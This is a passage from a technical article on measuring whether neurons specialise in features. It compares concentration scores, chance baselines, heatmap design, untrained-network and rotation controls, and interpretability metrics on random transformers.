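Even with the unit settled, a label depends on how one measures concentration. The top share uses only the largest entry. The gap, as used here, is the difference between the two largest shares. The effective number of features, which is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares, uses the whole row. The table gives all three measures for the seven neurons that Liao and colleagues label and two that they do not, again treating the entries as squares.

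| Neuron | Published label | Top share | Gap | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lucky | 0.56 | 0.37 | 2.8 |
| 3 | Lucky | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Lucky | 0.35 | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| 6 | Lucky | 0.43 | 0.31 | 4.2 |
| 1 | Mixed | 0.32 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 2 | Mixed | 0.34 | 0.05 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Mixed | 0.29 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 5 | None | 0.47 | 0.19 | 3.1 |
| 12 | None | 0.63 | 0.49 | 2.3 |
| Random direction | | 0.40 | 0.18 | 3.7 |

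Neurons 4 and 2 show the problem most clearly. Their top shares are almost the same, but Liao and colleagues call neuron 4 lucky and neuron 2 mixed. The gap between the top two features supports these labels, since neuron 4's leading feature is well ahead of the rest while neuron 2's top two are nearly equal. But by effective number of features, neuron 4 is more mixed than any of the three neurons labelled mixed, because it spreads the rest of its weight over many features.

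The published labels follow the gap almost exactly. Each lucky neuron has a gap of at least 0.20, and each mixed one has a gap of 0.05. Most people probably judge a heatmap by this gap, because one dark cell stands out on a pale background even if the background cells add up to more than the dark one. In neuron 4's row, for example, the background holds 65% of the total.

The best score depends on the use. The top share is the most direct measure of whether a single feature can describe the neuron, because it gives the fraction that the description covers. The gap is better for checking whether the choice of leading feature is secure. The effective number is better for measuring the amount of mixing, though it cannot distinguish two strong features from one strong feature with a long tail of weak ones. The chance value must be for whichever score the analyst uses.

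A neuron's label also depends on the list of features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is selective at the level of mammals but mixed at the level of species. Similarly, if features 1 and 3 were two versions of one broader feature, neuron 2 would have 63% of its subspace weight on that feature. About 3% of random directions have that much weight on a pair of features chosen in advance. But nine features form 36 pairs, so a random direction has on average about one pair that reaches this level. Merging features after seeing the heatmap can therefore make even a random direction look specialised.

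Scores based on a neuron's weights can also differ from scores based on its responses. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, present each feature alone at unit strength and divide the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. This top share is computed from outputs, so it includes the effect of the threshold. For example, the three-input neuron with weights (6, 3, 2) has a top share of 0.80 by weight but 1 by response, because its threshold of 4 blocks feature 2 when it appears alone.

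### Fixed cut-offs

Instead of comparing each neuron with chance, one can count the neurons above a fixed level. In their first experiment, Liao and colleagues count the neurons whose absolute cosine with a minority feature exceeds 0.3. In their second, they record the largest absolute cosine with a minority feature in the layer. Both experiments vary the minority features' frequency parameter from 0.1 to 1.0 at three noise levels, with 500 inputs and 100 repetitions per setting. The count and the maximum both rise with frequency, which Liao and colleagues present as direct support for their theory.

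Random weights almost never pass this cut-off, but random directions in the feature subspace often do, so the count is weak evidence of specialisation. If 60% of a neuron's squared length lies in a nine-dimensional feature subspace and its direction there is random, the neuron passes for a given feature 27% of the time. If the workshop table's entries are read as squares, its rate is close to this: 31 of the 117 entries (26%) reach 0.09, the square of the cut-off, and neuron 8 passes for four features.

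The count can also rise with frequency without any change in specialisation. Suppose again that 60% of each neuron's squared length lies in the feature subspace, and that each component is a random starting value multiplied by a growth factor. If the four minority components grow half as much as the five majority ones, about 9% of neurons pass for a given minority feature. If all nine grow equally, 27% pass because the minority feature grew faster, although no neuron favours it selectively.

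The maximum has the same weakness and also depends on the size of the layer. If 24 neurons each have 60% of their squared length in the subspace, in random directions, the largest absolute cosine with a given feature is typically about 0.53. A larger layer would have a higher maximum because it has more neurons. Experiments 1 and 2 therefore support the prediction that rarer features end up with weaker alignment, but not the prediction that fewer neurons specialise in them. One could test the second prediction by reporting the fraction of neurons in the layer for which the minority feature has the top share and that share is above the chance level.

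A stricter cut-off can work if the analyst checks it against a suitable baseline. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. Each cluster has a mean, which identifies it, and its own predictive direction, which determines the correct output. They call a neuron specialised if its weights have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane spanned by one cluster's mean and predictive direction. This means at least 81% of the squared weight length must lie in that plane.

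Their baseline is a published precedent for randomising only part of a neuron. They randomised each neuron's direction separately within the space of cluster means and the space of predictive directions, keeping the weight length in each space and leaving the weights on irrelevant inputs unchanged. No randomised neuron reached 0.9. In the trained networks, 16% of active neurons reached it with ReLU and 78% with GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU. Because the baseline preserves how much weight lies in each space, the comparison shows whether neurons concentrated on one cluster, separately from whether their weights moved into the relevant spaces. The 0.3 cut-off has not been checked against a baseline like this.

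Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested whether specialised neurons fire selectively, by measuring how much of each neuron's mean squared output came from its own cluster. The share was more than half for 66% of specialised neurons with ReLU and 46% with GELU. Even a cosine of 0.9 does not guarantee selective firing, so a heatmap of weights cannot replace measuring how the neurons respond.

The exact cut-off matters less when neurons fall into separate groups. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic (responding to a single feature) if its response score exceeds 0.999, and describe that value as "an arbitrary choice". The choice has little effect in their networks because a large group of neurons scores almost exactly 1. The top shares in the workshop table run from 0.25 to 0.63 with no obvious break, so any cut-off in that range would give different labels to neurons that are nearly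 alike.

### Drawing the heatmap

A heatmap should give the same unit in its title, caption and colour bar, because its interpretation can depend heavily on one label, as in the workshop figure. Squared cosines are the better unit for perpendicular features because they add up across a row. If the sign of the alignment matters, as it does with an ordinary ReLU, a second panel can show the signed cosines.

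The initial weights belong beside the trained ones, on the same colour scale. In the published example, the initial panel would be almost blank, since the largest of 216 random entries is typically near 0.017 and the workshop scale extends beyond 0.35. Readers could see how much training had changed the weights, but the initial values would be too faint to show whether neuron 0 already leaned towards feature 4.

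Normalising each row into shares makes initial and trained preferences directly comparable. It also shows how concentrated each neuron is, which raw values can obscure. The darkest cell in the workshop heatmap is neuron 5's 0.37 on feature 4, but neuron 12, with 0.31 on the same feature, is much more concentrated. Normalisation hides how much weight each neuron has in the feature subspace, so the heatmap should include the raw row sums in an extra column.

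A heatmap should show every neuron, or a sample chosen without regard to the result. The workshop heatmap shows the first 13 of 30 neurons, which is a reasonable sample if the numbering is arbitrary. Abedsoltan and colleagues chose the neurons in their illustrations partly for their high scores. They disclose this and report statistics for the whole population separately, which is the right way to use selected examples.

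Comparing the percentages also requires their denominators. Abedsoltan and colleagues count only active neurons, which they define as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance. A neuron's importance depends on the size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The ReLU network had about 3,900 active neurons out of 4,096, and the GELU network had only about 430. So 16% of the ReLU network's active neurons is roughly 610 specialised neurons, while 78% of the GELU network's is about 335.

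Sorting the rows of a heatmap can produce a clear diagonal even when no neuron has learned to specialise. Suppose 24 neurons point in random directions in a nine-dimensional subspace, and someone sorts them by the feature on which each one peaks. The largest entry in each row then falls on a staircase running from one corner of the heatmap to the other. The cells on the staircase have an average share of 0.40, more than five times the average of 0.075 for the other cells.

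Sorting is still useful for large layers. Jermyn and colleagues sort neurons by response score and features by the neuron that each activates most strongly, and their most selective networks show clean lines. These lines are convincing because little response falls outside them. In one network, 503 of the 512 features each have exactly one neuron that responds to that feature and to almost nothing else, whereas random directions would leave far more response off the lines. As a safeguard, one can draw a heatmap of random directions next to the real one, sorted by the same rule, and judge the real diagonal by how much it exceeds the random one.

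### A classification procedure

The following procedure uses both baselines and leaves a neuron unclassified if the data are inconclusive. Its numerical levels apply to 24 neurons with 500 inputs and nine perpendicular features.

1. Before looking at the heatmap, fix the list of features, the score and the cut-offs. Then compute the squared cosines, the row sums and the shares.
2. Compare each row sum with the input-space baseline. Random weights produce a row sum above about 0.05 anywhere in the table only 5% of the time. Call neurons below that level unaligned.
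3. Call a neuron specialised if its top share exceeds the feature-subspace level for the whole table, which is 0.83. If the features differ in frequency, it must also exceed the level from a simulation with unequal growth.
4. Call a neuron mixed if its top share is below one half, its second-largest entry is at least half its largest, and both entries exceed 0.027. The two halves are conventions, and an analyst can choose others in advance.
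5. Call every other neuron undecided.

"Mixed" here describes only the trained weights. The procedure never labels a neuron "lucky", because that would require the starting weights. An undecided neuron may well be specialised, because the threshold of 0.83 is set high to limit false alarms across the whole table. A specialised neuron with a top share of 0.7 would fall below it. The lower threshold of 0.64 applies to a single neuron chosen before training.

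For the 13 printed neurons, the corrected level for the top share is slightly lower, at about 0.81. If the entries are squared cosines, all 13 neurons are aligned and none qualifies as specialised. Neurons 1, 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 are mixed, and neurons 0, 3, 4, 6 and 12 are undecided. The three printed neurons that Liao and colleagues call mixed are therefore also mixed under this procedure, but the four they call lucky are undecided. If the entries are absolute cosines, neurons 0 and 12 qualify as specialised.

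## Comparing trained neurons with untrained ones

An analyst who has both the starting and trained weights of a network can test whether a neuron's random starting weights determined which feature it ended up with and, separately, whether training concentrated the neuron on that feature. Untrained networks also help check the chance baselines, since they have whatever preferences the architecture and inputs produce without any learning.

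### Four controls

The table starts with the control that gives the strongest evidence about an individual neuron.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same neuron before and after training | Neuron, inputs, random draw | Training | The effect of training on that neuron |
| Same architecture with fresh random weights | Architecture, inputs | All the weights | Alignment or selectivity beyond what architecture and inputs produce |
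| Many training seeds | Architecture, data, training method | Random draw | Results that depend on the draw |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs, training method | Link between inputs and labels | Results that depend on the task |

The before-and-after comparison is the strongest because each neuron is its own baseline. Top shares vary so much between random directions that the average over 24 neurons looks unusual only above about 0.45. But a neuron's top share does not change if training multiplies all its feature components by the same factor. A rise from 0.40 to 0.43 in nearly every neuron would therefore be good evidence in a paired comparison, although it would not be in an unpaired one.

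Neurons in a network with fresh random weights don't correspond to particular trained neurons, so the comparison is between whole layers. This comparison is the natural substitute when nobody saved the trained network's starting weights. It is also useful for deep layers, where what a unit responds to most strongly depends on all the random layers below it and the simple chance formulas no longer apply.

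Reseeding can change the starting weights or the order of the training examples, which usually have separate seeds. If a neuron gets the same feature whenever it has the same starting weights, whatever the order of the examples, then the starting weights determined the feature. When the starting weights change, neuron 7 in one run does not correspond to neuron 7 in the next, so the analyst has to compare layer totals, such as the number of neurons that peak on each feature. In the workshop heatmap, none of the 13 printed neurons peaks on feature 3. If the same gap appeared in most of 20 runs, the likely cause would be the data or the training method, whereas if a different feature were missing each time, the cause would be the random seeds.

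*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large number. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The language model was identical each time, so the disagreement is not evidence about luck in its own training. But a feature found by one autoencoder may be missing from the next, which makes it an unreliable reference point for measuring how neurons change.

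Shuffling the labels removes any real link between the inputs and the labels, so any alignment that remains must come from the inputs, the training method or the memorisation of particular examples. Memorisation matters because large networks can fit random labels. Tian and colleagues suggest as an intuition, without proving it, that random labels can be treated as the output of a teacher network with very many nodes, each of which overlaps with some student nodes by luck. If so, a student trained on shuffled labels would still have lucky nodes, but they would align with directions that help it memorise. Contrastive learning has no labels to shuffle, but an analyst could shuffle the pairs instead, so that the two inputs in a "related" pair share features only by coincidence.

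### The paired comparison

The procedure needs little beyond a copy of the starting weights.

1. Save the weights before the first update, and again at several points early in training.
2. Compute each neuron's squared cosines with all the features, at the start and after training, and record its leading feature each time.
3. Set aside neurons whose trained row sum is no larger than random weights would give. Training barely moved them towards the features, so they may keep their leading feature for no interesting reason.
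4. Count how many of the remaining neurons kept their leading feature.
5. Calculate how much each neuron's top share changed.

With nine perpendicular features, each is equally likely to be a neuron's leading feature at the start. If the starting weights did not affect the outcome, a neuron would keep its leading feature with probability 1/9, even if training drove every neuron to the same feature. Of 24 neurons, two or three would keep their leading feature by chance, and six or more would do so only 4% of the time. If the features overlap, some are more likely than others to lead at the start. The analyst can then estimate the chance rate by repeatedly pairing each neuron's trained row with the starting row of a different neuron chosen at random.

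A high rate is evidence that the neuron got its feature by chance, and a rise in top share is evidence that training specialised the neuron. The neuron from the first section, which started with weights (2, 1, 2) and a top share of 0.80, shows how the two results can combine.

| Trained weights | Leading feature | Top share | Interpretation if typical of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 2) | Feature 1, as before | 0.80 | Luck chose the feature, and training did not specialise the neuron |
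| (18, 3, 2) | Feature 1, as before | 0.97 | Luck chose the feature, and training specialised the neuron |
| (3, 18, 2) | Feature 2 | 0.97 | Training specialised the neuron and overrode its start |
| (3, 4, 2) | Feature 2 | 0.64 | Training overrode the start and made the neuron more mixed |

One neuron cannot settle the matter, since with two features it would keep its leader half the time by chance.

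Unequal feature frequencies complicate both results. Suppose that five of nine features are common and the rest are rare, and that in every neuron, training makes the common features' components grow twice as much as the rare ones'. Every neuron whose top feature was common at the start keeps that top feature, but only about 18% of those whose top feature was rare do. Overall, 63% of neurons keep their top feature. Top shares also rise on average, although no neuron has specialised.

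The saved weights allow a correction for feature growth shared across the layer. For each feature, the correction uses the median ratio of trained to starting components across the layer, ignoring signs. Multiplying every neuron's starting component by that ratio gives the top share each neuron would have if the feature's growth did not depend on the neuron. Top shares that consistently exceed this prediction are evidence of specialisation.

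The comparison should include all the aligned neurons, whatever their starting shares. If training scrambled the directions completely, the shares of neurons picked for starting high would mostly fall and the shares of those picked for starting low would mostly rise, even with no overall change in the layer's shares.

### Evidence that starting weights matter

In 2019, Tian and colleagues used ranks to measure persistence. One of their teacher networks had layers of 50, 75, 100 and 125 nodes, and the student had ten times as many in each layer. After training, they found the student node whose output correlated best with each teacher node, then looked up its rank at the start and at later stages, on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last. If the start made no difference, the average rank would be about 0.5. They repeated every experiment five times with different seeds. These ranks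 are the evidence for the early lead described in the first section. That lead was clearest after the first epoch.

The correlations after training have to be compared with their values before it. In the lowest layer, the best match for each of the 50 teacher nodes is picked from 500 student nodes, so its correlation is bound to be fairly high before any training. The evidence for trained specialisation is that the average best correlation rose, and in the lowest layer moved towards 1.

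A separate simulation comes closer to a causal test because Tian and colleagues set the initial advantage themselves. They gave 20 student nodes starting weights that mixed a teacher node's weights with random noise, and varied the proportions. The other student nodes started from noise alone. Over 32 repetitions, a strong head start made the other nodes' outgoing weights shrink quickly, leaving the favoured nodes clearly ahead. When the incoming weights had only a weak head start, the gap did not widen during training, even if the outgoing weights had started close to the teacher's. The simulation does not show how often ordinary random initialisation gives a large enough advantage.

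Tian and colleagues also varied the student's width from one to 50 times the teacher's. Wider students matched their teachers more closely and more steadily, as expected if extra nodes give more chances of a good start, but the widest were slow to converge. With a fixed set of training inputs, improvement stalled after a few iterations. They attribute this to nodes that hardly any inputs activate, and suspect that it explains their weaker results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

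More recent curves in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show how individual neurons diverge. The paper studies a simplified Mamba block, which reads a sequence and uses a gate to control how much each item affects its memory. Ordinary ReLU neurons then process the block's output. Each of the two classes has one relevant feature, and each neuron's fixed output weight assigns it to one class. A neuron counts as lucky if its starting weights have any positive overlap with its own class's feature. By symmetry, about half of all neurons qualify, so this standard is much looser than Liao and colleagues'.

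The experiment had 50 neurons and 32 perpendicular features, 30 of them irrelevant to the class. In the plotted sample, the lucky neurons' alignment with the class-relevant feature rose steadily, while the unlucky neurons' alignment barely changed. Neither group moved along the irrelevant feature. These results match the theory. The unlucky neurons probably changed little because a ReLU neuron pointing away from a feature gives no output when the feature appears alone, and so receives no update from it. The test would be stronger if it also counted the lucky neurons whose alignment didn't grow and the unlucky ones whose alignment did.

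The simple retention count could be badly misleading here. At the start, a neuron's largest overlap is equally likely to be with any of the 32 features. Among neurons that go on to learn a class-relevant feature, only about one in 32 (3%) would have started with their largest overlap on that feature and so count as retained, even though the sign of a starting overlap determined which neurons grew. When training amplifies only some features, the analyst should find the largest starting overlap among those features alone, and record signs if the neurons are ordinary ReLUs.

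Shandirasegaran and colleagues also trained a deeper model with five Mamba blocks, which is closer to models used in practice. Its neuron weights had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with class-relevant features and 0.00 with irrelevant ones. This supports the prediction that training selects relevant features, but it doesn't show which neurons were lucky.

### A race instead of a lottery

Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, argues that a favourable start gives a neuron a head start which training then amplifies, and that the outcome is not fully settled at initialisation. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that sort inputs into two classes. Each neuron has a target direction, which early in training depends on the difference between the summed inputs of the two classes, counting only inputs that activate the neuron. Neurons first turn towards their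 targets and then grow. While the error is still high, a neuron's size a, defined as the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights, follows

a(t) ∝ exp(λ ‖γ‖ cos(δ) t)

Here t is training time, λ is the learning rate, δ is the angle between the neuron and its target, and ‖γ‖ measures the strength of the signal from the inputs that activate the neuron. Suppose two neurons with the same target start at equal size, with cos δ of 0.9 and 0.7. When λ‖γ‖t reaches 10, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as large as the second. At 20, it is about 55 times as large. The leading neurons then reduce the error, which weakens the signal for all the neurons that share the target, so the others rarely catch up.

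Pinson tested this on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 1,024 inputs and 250 hidden neurons. With 200 training images and very small starting weights, the angle at initialisation predicted to a large degree which neurons would end up largest. The angle after 500 steps, before the loss fell, predicted it very well. The exponential pattern was less clear with larger starting weights and weaker still with 2,000 images, but early angles remained predictive in both cases.

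Pinson gives several reasons why the starting weights cannot fully determine which neurons end up ahead. As a neuron's weights change direction, different inputs activate it, which changes its target. Groups of neurons with different targets also learn at different speeds, so a neuron that is behind early on may belong to a slow group. Once the loss begins to fall, targets can shift again and favour neurons that were behind. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that ranks after the first epoch were especially informative. The paired comparison should therefore include early checkpoints, which can show when each neuron's leading feature became settled.

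However, Pinson predicts the length of a neuron's weight vector, while the top share, which measures specialisation, depends only on the vector's direction. Pinson also treats a neuron as monosemantic if it aligns with a single target direction, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment that direction combines aeroplanes with cats and cars with birds. A perfectly aligned neuron could still count as mixed under any list of features that treats the four kinds of object separately.

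### Selective units in untrained vision networks

The features discussed so far are directions in a neuron's input space. In deeper layers, researchers usually test whether a unit responds more to one category of image than to others. Many units in untrained networks pass this test.

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested 100 untrained copies of the image-recognition network AlexNet, each with different random weights. They showed the networks faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of non-face object, matched for properties such as brightness, contrast and size. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other objects, with a standard deviation of 63 across networks. So finding 250 face-selective units in that layer of a trained network would not be evidence that training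 created them.

False positives can explain only a small part of the face-selective units that Baek and colleagues found among the 43,264 they tested. They used a threshold of P < 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests. If no unit had a real preference, about 43 would pass, and about 22 of those would favour faces. The observed number of face-selective units is more than ten times that. In the first two layers, however, only 0.008% and 0.047% of units were face-selective, no more than the 0.05% expected by chance. The share rose to between 0.49% and 0.58% in the last three layers.

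Selecting units for their response to certain images also exaggerates how strongly they prefer those images. Baek and colleagues therefore tested the selected units on four sets of new faces, and the preference persisted. The units also responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, which preserve local parts such as eyes but not their arrangement. On average, they preferred faces about as strongly as face-selective neurons in monkeys do, although the distributions of preference strength differed in shape.

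They also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value and found that the number of face-selective units hardly changed. This check is less demanding than it sounds. In a ReLU network with no biases or normalisation, rescaling all the weights multiplies every output by the same constant. The ranking of the images stays the same, so a test based on ranks would give the same result.

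In an earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) reported face-selective units in an AlexNet whose weights they had randomly permuted. Permuting a trained network's weights keeps their exact values but destroys their arrangement, so it is a stricter control than a fresh random draw when trained weights have an unusual distribution.

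Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that untrained networks also contain units that prefer a particular number of objects. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes the proposed mechanism, in which some units become more active as the number of objects increases and others become less active. A weighted sum of the two can peak at a number in between, without any unit having learned to count.

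*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* replicated the finding but also found differences between untrained and trained networks. In the untrained network, preferred numbers clustered at the extremes of the range, which suggests that many units simply responded more, or less, as the number grew. The units' average responses were also more variable than those of number-selective units in a network trained to classify objects. Counting selective units would miss both differences, so a comparison with an untrained network should also examine how preferences are distributed and how reliable they are.

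An untrained network can contain selective neurons that are little help on some tasks. *Challenging the Classical View* attached a trainable output layer to an untrained network and tested it on faces at an angle absent from the training images. Accuracy was about 16% for facial expressions, close to chance, and between 6% and 14% for identity, depending on the layer. These results are compatible with Baek and colleagues' claim that untrained units support face detection, which is easier than telling faces or expressions apart.

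These results are compatible with the tiny squared cosines expected of random weights, because a face is not a single direction in pixel space and a rank test can detect a modest preference if it is consistent across many images. The analyst can still use the paired procedure by replacing leading features with preferred categories and asking how often units that are face-selective after training were already face-selective before it.

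### Interpretability scores on random language models

The same problem affects automated methods for explaining language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had another language model explain when each one was active. They measured how well the explanations identified the words that activated the latents.

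In many settings, latents from randomised models scored about as well as latents from trained ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised curves overlapped. High scores were not automatic, since they fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with new noise every time the word occurred.

Most of the randomised models gave each word a consistent input vector, and random layers can preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to find. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent responded to the word "trainers" in texts about coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. Such a latent is easy to explain, but it responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

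Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the randomised ones with another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in randomised ones latents tended to stay tied to one or a few words. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different words and still had accurate explanations.

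Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not sufficient evidence of learned features. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested one model family, and they cite two studies with different results. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that similar scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap in their own results was also wider for small models. They add that rare words tend to match distinct concepts, whereas an important chess concept need not be rare.

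These results concern latents, not neurons, so they do not show how many of a random transformer's own neurons are specialised. But an analyst who scores neurons by how well someone can explain them faces the same risk, and should run the whole scoring procedure on a randomised version of the model. There are several ways to randomise a network, and each preserves different properties of the original.

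| Random version | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Saved starting weights | The trained network's own random draw |
| Fresh standard weights, as in Baek and colleagues | The architecture and the method of initialisation |
| Permuted weights, as in Song and colleagues | The exact set of weight values |
| Random weights with the trained mean and variance, as in Heap and colleagues | The overall size of the weights in each matrix |
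| The same, but with the trained input and output word vectors | Also what the model learned about individual words |

The choice of untrained model can affect the result of the comparison. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random models whose weights had the trained model's mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than its saved starting weights did. They suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights. Some of the difference between a trained model and its starting weights may therefore come from weight size, and a second comparison with size-matched random weights can show how much of the difference remains.

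## Testing neurons when the features are not known in advance

The cosines in the earlier sections require known feature directions. For networks trained on photographs or text, researchers instead collect inputs that people have labelled with concepts, such as "dog" or "plural noun", and measure how closely a neuron's activations follow each label.

A neuron can match a concept well without being specialised in it. The layer may carry the concept in most directions, so that any mixture of neurons would match it about as well. Rotating the layer tests for this. The match may also be an accident of searching thousands of neurons and concepts, which permuting the labels tests for.

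### Scoring a neuron against labels

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 images, 100 show a dog and 300 show grass. A neuron is active on 50 of the images, of which 40 show a dog and 30 show grass (some show both).

| Measure | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 40/110 = 0.36 | 30/320 = 0.09 |
| Correlation | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Squared correlation | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.110 | 0.015 |
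| Normalised mutual information | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Selectivity | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these holds. The squared correlation is the fraction of the variance in the neuron's activity that the label accounts for. Mutual information measures how much knowing the neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about the label, and it can detect nonlinear relationships. The normalised version here divides it by the average of the two variables' entropies, which measure how uncertain each variable is on its own.

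Selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total score over all the concepts on the list. It is the counterpart of the top share and shares its weakness of depending on the list. The average selectivity is one divided by the number of concepts, so a value of 0.05 is 1.2 times the average for 24 concepts but almost 18 times the average for 354.

The measures also differ in the scores they give by chance. A neuron active on 50 images picked at random would have a correlation of about zero with both concepts. But it would overlap with about 15 of the grass images, for an IoU of 0.045, and about five of the dog images, for an IoU of 0.034. Unrelated neurons therefore tend to have higher IoUs with more common concepts.

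### Comparing neurons with random mixtures

A layer's activations on one input form a vector a, with one entry per neuron. A rotation multiplies this vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all lengths and angles:

r = Qa

Each entry of r is a weighted sum of all the neurons. Multiplying r by the transpose of Q recovers a exactly, so the network's outputs do not change if the next layer first undoes the rotation.

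If one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to cars, each with strength 1, a 45-degree rotation produces one direction that responds to both with strength 0.71 and another that responds to cars with 0.71 and to dogs with −0.71. Dogs and cars are as easy to tell apart as before, but neither direction responds to only one of them. If the original neurons were already random mixtures, the rotation would replace them with other random mixtures, and the scores would stay much the same.

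The rotation control resembles the feature-subspace baseline. It keeps what the whole layer has learned and randomises only how that information is divided among individual directions. Neurons count as special if they score better than the rotated directions on the same measure.

An early comparison of this kind found that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked up the images that most strongly activated single units in a network trained on handwritten digits, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. In both cases, the images shared visible properties, such as a round stroke at the top of the digit. They found the same in AlexNet and concluded that the space of activations carries the meaning rather than the individual units.

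Szegedy and colleagues inspected the top images by eye and gave no numerical score. The most extreme examples along almost any direction will have something in common, and people are good at finding it. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis does not explain how a unit behaves on the rest of its inputs.

### Network Dissection

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim in *Network Dissection* with a score that covers a whole dataset. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions belonging to objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, then added colour labels automatically, for a total of 1,197 concepts.

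Their method scored each unit by how well its activations outlined a concept in the image. A unit in a convolutional layer produces a map of activations over the image. For each unit, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded across the dataset. They enlarged the map to the size of the labelled image, marked the area above the threshold, and computed the IoU between this area and the labelled region, summed over images. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept only the highest-scoring one. They measured a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts its units detected, which they called the number of unique detectors.

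The cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance. If a unit's active area is 0.5% of the total and unrelated to the concept, its expected IoU is at most about 0.005, however common the concept is. But a unit that counts as a detector under this cut-off can still be far from specialised. If the concept also covers 0.5% of the area, an IoU of 0.04 requires only about 8% of the unit's active area to fall on it. Keeping only the top label also hides mixed units, since a unit that passes the cut-off for both dogs and cars is counted once, under one label.

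Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. They drew a rotation uniformly at random and repeated the scoring procedure on the rotated directions. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

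In a longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. Interpretability dropped in both. To check that rotation does not make the layer less useful, they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original representation and 51.7% with a rotated one.

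They could also explain why visual inspection had suggested otherwise. For most of the five concepts they illustrate, the best single unit matched the concept better than the best rotated direction did. For some, such as heads, the top images for the rotated direction looked just as consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

These experiments are good evidence that a layer's individual units are special as a group, but weaker evidence about any one unit, because the rotated layer still had a fifth as many unique detectors as the original. To test a particular dog unit, an analyst would compare its IoU for dogs with the best IoU for dogs in each of many rotated layers.

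The rotation may also change more than the alignment of concepts with units. If a few units are much more active than the others, they dominate every random mixture, and many rotated directions will match the same few concepts. Scaling the units to equal variance before rotating would prevent this. In a layer with ReLUs, each unit outputs zero on many inputs, but a mixture of 256 units rarely does, so some of the difference between units and rotated directions may come from the nonlinearity and not from training. Rotating an untrained layer would show how much the nonlinearity contributes, which is worth checking because untrained networks also have selective units.

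Zhou and colleagues also took a network trained on objects, trained it further on places, and found that 139 of the 256 units kept the same top concept. When they trained a places network further on objects, 135 did. Both runs started from trained weights rather than random ones, so the figures are evidence that units keep their roles, but not that luck assigned them. Units also changed roles within a single training run, with two detecting roads before they came to detect cars and aeroplanes.

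The automatic labels are imperfect. Human raters judged 71% of those in the last convolutional layer to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to a clear concept and still score badly because the concept is missing from the list.

### Clusters in a population of neurons

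Neuroscientists have a test called PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity) that needs no concept labels. It checks whether the neurons in a population fall into groups with similar responses or each neuron is a random mixture.

*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* applies this kind of test to 2,380 cells in a brain region involved in choice.

1. Record each cell's activity in nine types of trial, in 10-millisecond steps over 1.5 seconds. This gives 1,350 numbers per cell.
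2. Reduce these to eight numbers per cell by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the cells differ most.
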